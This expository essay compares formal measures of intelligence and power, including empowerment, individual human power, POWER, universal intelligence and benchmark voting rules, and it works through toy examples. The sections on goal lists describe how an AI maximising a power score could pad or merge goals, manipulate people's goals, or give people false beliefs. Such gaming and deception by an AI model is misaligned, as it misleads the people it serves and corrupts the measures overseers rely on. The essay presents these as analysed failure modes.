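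This objection to using empowerment alone is convincing, but it relies on a list of goals that leaves out the switches. Suppose instead that every state counts as a goal, where a state combines a location with a setting of all seven switches. In three steps, the person can reach 64 of these states with the switches, including the current one, and only five with the rooms. Without discounting, individual power would then be 6 bits for the switches and 2.3 bits for the rooms, so, like empowerment, it would be higher for the switches.

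### An interface that always gives the wrong result

High revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. Suppose someone has one of two goals, and an interface delivers what they ask for 90% of the time. The rest of the time, it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. Revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone rewires the interface so that asking for either goal delivers the other. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still work out the goal from the result, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person now never gets what they want, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

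Empowerment doesn't change either, because the person can still produce both results. The example assumes that people keep acting as before, but most would soon notice the swap and ask for the opposite, which would return their capability for each goal to 0.9. Whether the measure detects the problem therefore depends on how accurately it models people's behaviour.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a minimum for revelation that a company could estimate from records of how people use its system. They calculate it by comparing how often people attain their goals with how often a path would satisfy a randomly chosen goal, and the goals can overlap. Suppose there are eight goals, people attain theirs 80% of the time, and a path satisfies two of the goals on average. A path would then satisfy a randomly chosen goal 25% of the time, and revelation would be at least 0.96 bits. If people never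 attained their goals, the minimum would still be 0.42 bits, because consistent failure is also informative. Anyone who monitors this number therefore has to check that people succeed more often than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system to raise the number, because this would corrupt the measurement.

### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to compare the measures in environments that weren't designed to make them differ. In every state, a person had eight actions that could lead to five outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. The researchers drew each action's outcome probabilities at random. The person always took the action most likely to produce the goal. The simulation had only one step and no discounting, and ζ was 1.

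The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. The averages were 0.585 bits for empowerment, 0.497 for revelation, 0.274 for the floor and 1.228 for individual power. Revelation was far below its limit of 2.32 bits, mostly because different actions often led to the same outcome. A smaller loss, 0.138 bits on average, came from pairs of goals for which the same action was best.

| Comparison | Same best state out of 50 | Rank correlation |
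|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 57.8% | 0.75 |
| Revelation and the floor | 41.8% | 0.62 |
| Empowerment and the floor | Not reported | 0.58 |

In these environments the floor always ranks states in the same order as individual power, so the second row also compares revelation with individual power. The measures agree on the best state much more often than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this agreement as close to a coin flip, but two unrelated scores would pick the same state only 2% of the time. When the measures disagree, they are often still close. On average, the state with the highest floor had more revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment. Agreement was lower in environments with more actions and outcomes.

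Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these environments favour agreement because every outcome is a goal and nobody has rewired anything. The results also provide little evidence about the preference for reliable attainment. When ζ = 1, a value the original axioms exclude, individual power ranks states by the plain mean of the capabilities.

### Who writes the list of goals?

Neutrality gives every goal on the list the same weight, so choosing the list amounts to choosing a prior. Suppose the list contains only eating and travelling. Someone who can only eat and someone who can only travel both have 0 bits of power. If we replace travelling with 16 destinations, the traveller has 4 bits. If we then replace eating with 32 dishes, the eater has 5 bits, more than the traveller. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others could distort the measure.

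Their requirement that every state satisfy some goal hardly limits the choice of goals. A list whose only goal is "anything at all" meets it, but always gives everyone 0 bits. They suggest avoiding a separate list by making every state a goal, at least in worlds where no two histories lead to the same state. In 2025, they had rejected single states as too specific in complex environments, because such goals would behave badly when someone refined the world model. With states as goals, the score, like POWER, also depends on how the model divides the world into states.

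An AI system that maximised individual power could exploit any control it had over the list of goals. Adding 1,000 trivial goals that a person can already attain would raise their power from 2 bits to almost 10 without helping them. Merging goals can also raise power. If four outcomes each occur with probability 1/4 whatever someone does, treating them as a single goal raises that person's power from −2 bits to 0 at ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" lists and models of this kind. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say they are studying the problem and a possible fix in a companion manuscript.

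Fixing the list of goals in advance would stop a system from editing it directly, but the system could still favour whatever the list covers in most detail. Suppose someone can attain eight goals for certain, seven about shopping and one about privacy. If the system took away their privacy but made two more shopping goals attainable, their measured power would rise from 3 bits to 3.17. Heitzig and Potham have the robot maximise only softly, so it usually but not always takes the action with the highest score. This reduces the damage from such errors but doesn't correct the list.

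A system could also influence the people themselves. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post about AI alignment, argues that human goals are partly undetermined and easy to manipulate, and that nobody has a principled way to distinguish good advice from manipulation. Individual power doesn't depend on which goal someone has, so a system is neither directly rewarded nor penalized for changing that goal. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate and so attain more goals.

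They also suggest replacing the equal weights with probabilities that the system updates as it learns what people want. This would give less weight to goals that hardly anyone has. But the system would then have to form beliefs about people's actual goals, which the measure was designed to avoid.

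## Scoring an agent compared with scoring a situation

Success depends on three things: the policy π that an agent follows, the situation s it is in, and the goal g. We can write V(π, s, g) for the resulting value. Universal intelligence keeps the policy fixed and averages over situations and goals together, since one program supplies both. POWER keeps the situation fixed, takes the best policy for each goal and then averages over goals. Leaving out POWER's normalisation, the two kinds of score are

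agent score(π) = Σ w(s, g) × V(π, s, g),

situation score(s) = Σ w(g) × max over π of V(π, s, g).

### Maximising before or after averaging

One could also average first and then maximise, to find the single policy with the highest average value across all the goals. Legg and Hutter use this order to define the upper limit of universal intelligence, which is AIXI's score. For the same situation and weights, this order can't give a higher score than POWER's, because no policy can do better at a goal than one chosen for that goal alone.

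In the earlier no-free-lunch example with levers, every fixed policy earns 1/2 per step on average, because the environments have equal weight and each choice pays in exactly half of them. The situation score is 3/4 with two levers but 1/2 with one, because the policy can change between environments to use whichever lever pays.

Scoring a situation takes the maximum value for each goal before averaging, which is also why a situation with all of another's options and more never scores lower, whatever the goal distribution. Fixed policies can't be ordered this way because every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments.

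### Two robots in two places

Suppose a handyman robot and a courier robot can each work in a town or in a remote cabin. The table gives their chances of success at three jobs:

| Place | Robot | Cook a meal | Repair a radio | Fetch medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Handyman | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Town | Courier | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Town | Better robot for each job | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
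| Cabin | Handyman | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cabin | Courier | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cabin | Better robot for each job | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With equal weights on places and jobs, the handyman has an agent score of 0.6 and the courier 0.4. If these are the only two policies available, the town has a situation score of 0.9 and the cabin 0.5.

The handyman has a higher average than the courier in both the cabin and the town, but the courier in the town succeeds more often than the handyman in the cabin. Someone who saw only those two results might think the courier was more capable. A longer record can mislead in the same way. If the handyman spends 90% of its time in the cabin and the courier spends 90% in the town, their overall success rates are 0.44 and 0.56. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

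The opposite error is to treat the town's 0.9 as a forecast of what an agent there will achieve. Neither robot averages above 0.8, and reaching 0.9 would require someone to give each job to the right robot. The handyman succeeds twice as often in the town as in the cabin, although it is no more capable there. The success rate in the town also rises when the handyman replaces the courier, which doesn't make the town a better place to work.

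### Who has to know the goal?

In universal intelligence, the agent has to work out its goal from its rewards. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but that would limit each agent to one goal. POWER uses the best policy for each goal, so the agent acts as if it already knew the whole reward function and how the environment works. The version of POWER for agents that can't find the best policy still gives them the reward function.

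How much this difference matters depends on whether the agent can recover from a wrong guess. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 at every press and the other gives nothing, and each is equally likely to be the rewarding one. An agent that knows the right button gets 1 per press. An agent that has to find out gets the first press right half the time and every later press right, so it averages 0.5 over one press, 0.95 over ten and 0.995 over a hundred. But if the first press permanently disables the other button, the second agent averages 0.5 over any number of presses.

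The average of the maximum values for each goal, minus the maximum of the average value across goals, is the value of knowing the goal in advance. This difference can't be negative, because free information never hurts an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney cites this result as Good's theorem.

Heitzig and Potham make a different assumption about who knows the goal in their measure of human power. The person knows their own goal, but the robot that calculates the score doesn't. Because the measure accounts for the person's mistakes, it scores a particular person in a particular situation, like a single robot's row in the table. The score can rise if the situation improves or the person becomes more skilled. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect that a robot maximising it would teach people useful skills. Teaching wouldn't raise a score based on the best possible policy, because that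 score is calculated as if everyone already had perfect skill.

One of their examples concerns a robot that can carry out either of two irreversible orders. The person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.99. Their formula gives the person a capability of 0.89 for the goal they want if the robot obeys immediately, and 0.96 if the robot asks for confirmation once and starts again when the person doesn't confirm. Confirmation would only delay someone who never made mistakes, lowering their capability from 0.99 to 0.98. A score that assumed perfect choices would therefore fall slightly when this safeguard was added.

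### Stretching the scale of one goal

The scale on which we measure success at each goal acts as a second weight on that goal. Multiplying all the results for one goal by 10 has the same effect on the sum as multiplying that goal's weight by 10.

Suppose a successful delivery brings ten boxes of medicine, and we record the expected number of boxes instead of the chance of success. In the town, the handyman now averages 2.6 and the courier 3.3, which reverses their ranking. This happens whenever a delivery brings more than three boxes. Recording ten boxes per delivery has the same effect on the ranking as raising medicine's share of the weight from 33% to 83%. But adding the same amount to every robot's result on one job would not change the ranking.

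This problem remains under Legg and Hutter's bound, which caps an environment's total reward at 1 but allows it to be much lower. If two equally complex environments have maximum total rewards of 1 and 0.01, the second can affect the score only a hundredth as much. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that any environment has a counterpart identical except for rewards 10,000 times as large, and another with tiny rewards. Both are legitimate environments in Alexander's setting, which doesn't cap total reward at 1.

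POWER similarly lets goals with a wider range of rewards count for more. A goal whose rewards all lie between 0.45 and 0.55 can make two situations differ in value by at most 0.1, while a goal that uses the whole range from 0 to 1 can make them differ by up to 1. Stretching all of an agent's utilities equally doesn't change its choices, so Tarsney can put every agent's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 without loss. The scale matters only when we add up results across goals, and Tarsney avoids doing that by asking how likely a random agent is to choose each situation.

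An obvious fix is to rescale each goal so that the worst result counts as 0 and the best as 1, but a robot's score then depends on which other robots are included. With only the two robots in the town, the handyman averages 0.67 and the courier 0.33. Suppose we add a third robot that always fails at meals and radios and fetches medicine 70% of the time. The handyman and the courier now both average 0.67, though neither has changed. The third robot widened the range of results on the handyman's two best jobs, so the handyman's lead there counts for less.

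Heitzig and Potham avoid arbitrary units by measuring success at every goal as a discounted probability. This also prevents what philosophers call a utility monster, an imaginary being whose enormous satisfaction would outweigh everyone else's. But a common range doesn't make goals equally important. Without a further weight, a slightly better chance of a good meal counts as much as the same improvement in someone's chance of getting life-saving medicine. (The exponent ζ then determines how much a gain from 0.8 to 0.9 counts compared with one from 0.1 to 0.2.)

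### Mean, majority and worst case

The mean is the default overall score for many collections of AI tests, such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). Critics object that it is sensitive to outliers and that improvements on different tasks may not be comparable. Developers can also easily raise a model's mean by training it specifically for the task with the most room for improvement. A model that trails by 0.02 on average over ten tasks can catch up by gaining 0.2 on one of them.

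Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Only the order of the agents on each task matters, so nobody has to make the scales comparable. A third option is to judge each agent by its worst result. The next table applies all three rules to the two robots in the town, and gives the leader's result first:

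| Rule | Original scale | Medicine × 10 | Medicine ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Handyman, 0.80 to 0.60 | Courier, 3.30 to 2.60 | Handyman, 0.62 to 0.33 |
| Majority of jobs | Handyman, 2 to 1 | Handyman, 2 to 1 | Handyman, 2 to 1 |
| Worst case | Handyman, 0.60 to 0.30 | Handyman, 0.90 to 0.30 | Courier, 0.09 to 0.06 |

Stretching the scale changes which robot has the highest mean score, and shrinking it changes which has the best worst-case score. The winner by majority vote stays the same, but a majority vote ignores how large each win is. A robot that was slightly better at two jobs and useless at the third would still win. The number of votes also depends on how we divide the jobs, since counting breakfast and dinner separately would give cooking two votes. Lanctot and colleagues let the evaluator set the weights, and consider this an advantage.

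#### When majorities go in a circle

Suppose one goal ranks three agents in the order A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. In a majority vote among the goals, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Arrow's theorem shows that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With finitely many voters and at least three candidates, a rule must copy one voter if it always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two candidates only by how voters order those two.

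Evaluators therefore still have to choose a voting rule. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, agent C beats both A and B in most of five sporting events, but two common ways of awarding points tie A and C. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which assign probabilities to the agents so that no other assignment would win a majority comparison on average. In the circle above, this method gives each agent a probability of 1/3.

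*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cases where the conflict doesn't arise. It examines whether language models can be placed on a single line so that each of three metrics has one peak and ranks models lower as they get further from it in either direction. With an odd number of metrics, such rankings can't produce a majority cycle.

Alexander uses the fact that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to infinitely many voters. Each environment votes on which of two agents is more intelligent, and an ultrafilter determines which groups of environments win. For any group, either it wins or the remaining environments do, but not both. Adding environments to a winning group keeps it winning, and the overlap of two winning groups also wins. If agent A beats B in one winning group and B beats C in another, A beats C in their overlap, so the ranking can't be circular.

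This gives a consistent ranking in which no single environment determines the result, but it has two serious drawbacks. No finite group of environments can outweigh the rest, whereas in universal intelligence a finite group of simple environments has nearly all the weight. Also, nobody can write down an explicit ultrafilter of this kind.

A large group of environments can also have no influence on the ranking. For example, an agent could act like A if its first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. One of these two groups of environments must win, so the combined agent ranks equal to A or to B, regardless of its results in the other group. The choice of winning groups therefore affects the ranking much as weights affect an average. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same method because it is easier to handle mathematically than Legg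 and Hutter's infinite sum.

Turner and colleagues define POWER as a mean over goals, whereas their "for most" comparisons count rearranged goal distributions. They attribute the earlier example, a detour to a state with more POWER, to the difference between a mean and a median.

#### Letting an opponent choose the weights

Scoring an agent by its worst result requires no weights, but one impossible goal can make the score useless. In the cabin, both robots have a worst result of 0. If we include all computable environments, every agent has a worst result of 0, because some environments never give any reward.

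Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a milder version of worst-case scoring. It sets the weights on tasks as if an opponent were choosing them to keep the agents' scores low. In the town, the opponent would put 1/3 of the weight on radios, 2/3 on medicine and none on meals, and both robots would score 0.7. Lanctot and colleagues object that this method can discard most of the tasks, requires task scores on comparable scales and can be very sensitive to which agents are included.

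### The measures side by side

The last column lists changes that can't alter a ranking, except for C-test ONE, where it gives an experimental result.

| Measure | What it scores | What it averages or combines | Choices that remain | Changes that leave the ranking intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | An agent | Total reward in all computable environments | Reference machine, timing and scale of rewards | Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number |
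| AIQ | An agent | Reward per step in randomly generated programs | Programming language, episode length, which programs to discard | Removing programs in which every agent earns the same on average |
| C-test ONE | A language model | Accuracy at different difficulties, using a fitted curve | Reference model, source of the items | Switching among the three reference models tested, which barely changed the ranking |
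| Darwin-Wallace distribution | An agent among other agents | Reward in many societies | Two reference machines, number of agents, rules for death and replacement | Multiplying all the final weights by the same positive number |
| POWER | A situation | Best achievable reward for each goal | Goal distribution, discount factor, division into states | Any new goal distribution, if one situation offers every future that the other offers |
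| "For most" comparisons | Two situations | Votes among rearranged goal distributions | What to permute, how to weight the rearrangements | Any new starting distribution, if one situation has a copy of the other's options |
| Empowerment | A situation | Information carried from actions to observations | Sensor, number of steps, resolution or noise | Renaming actions or observations, adding duplicate actions |
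| Individual human power | A person in a situation | Capabilities for a list of goals | List of goals, model of behaviour, ζ, discount factor | Adding goals that are unattainable in every situation, multiplying all capabilities by the same positive number |
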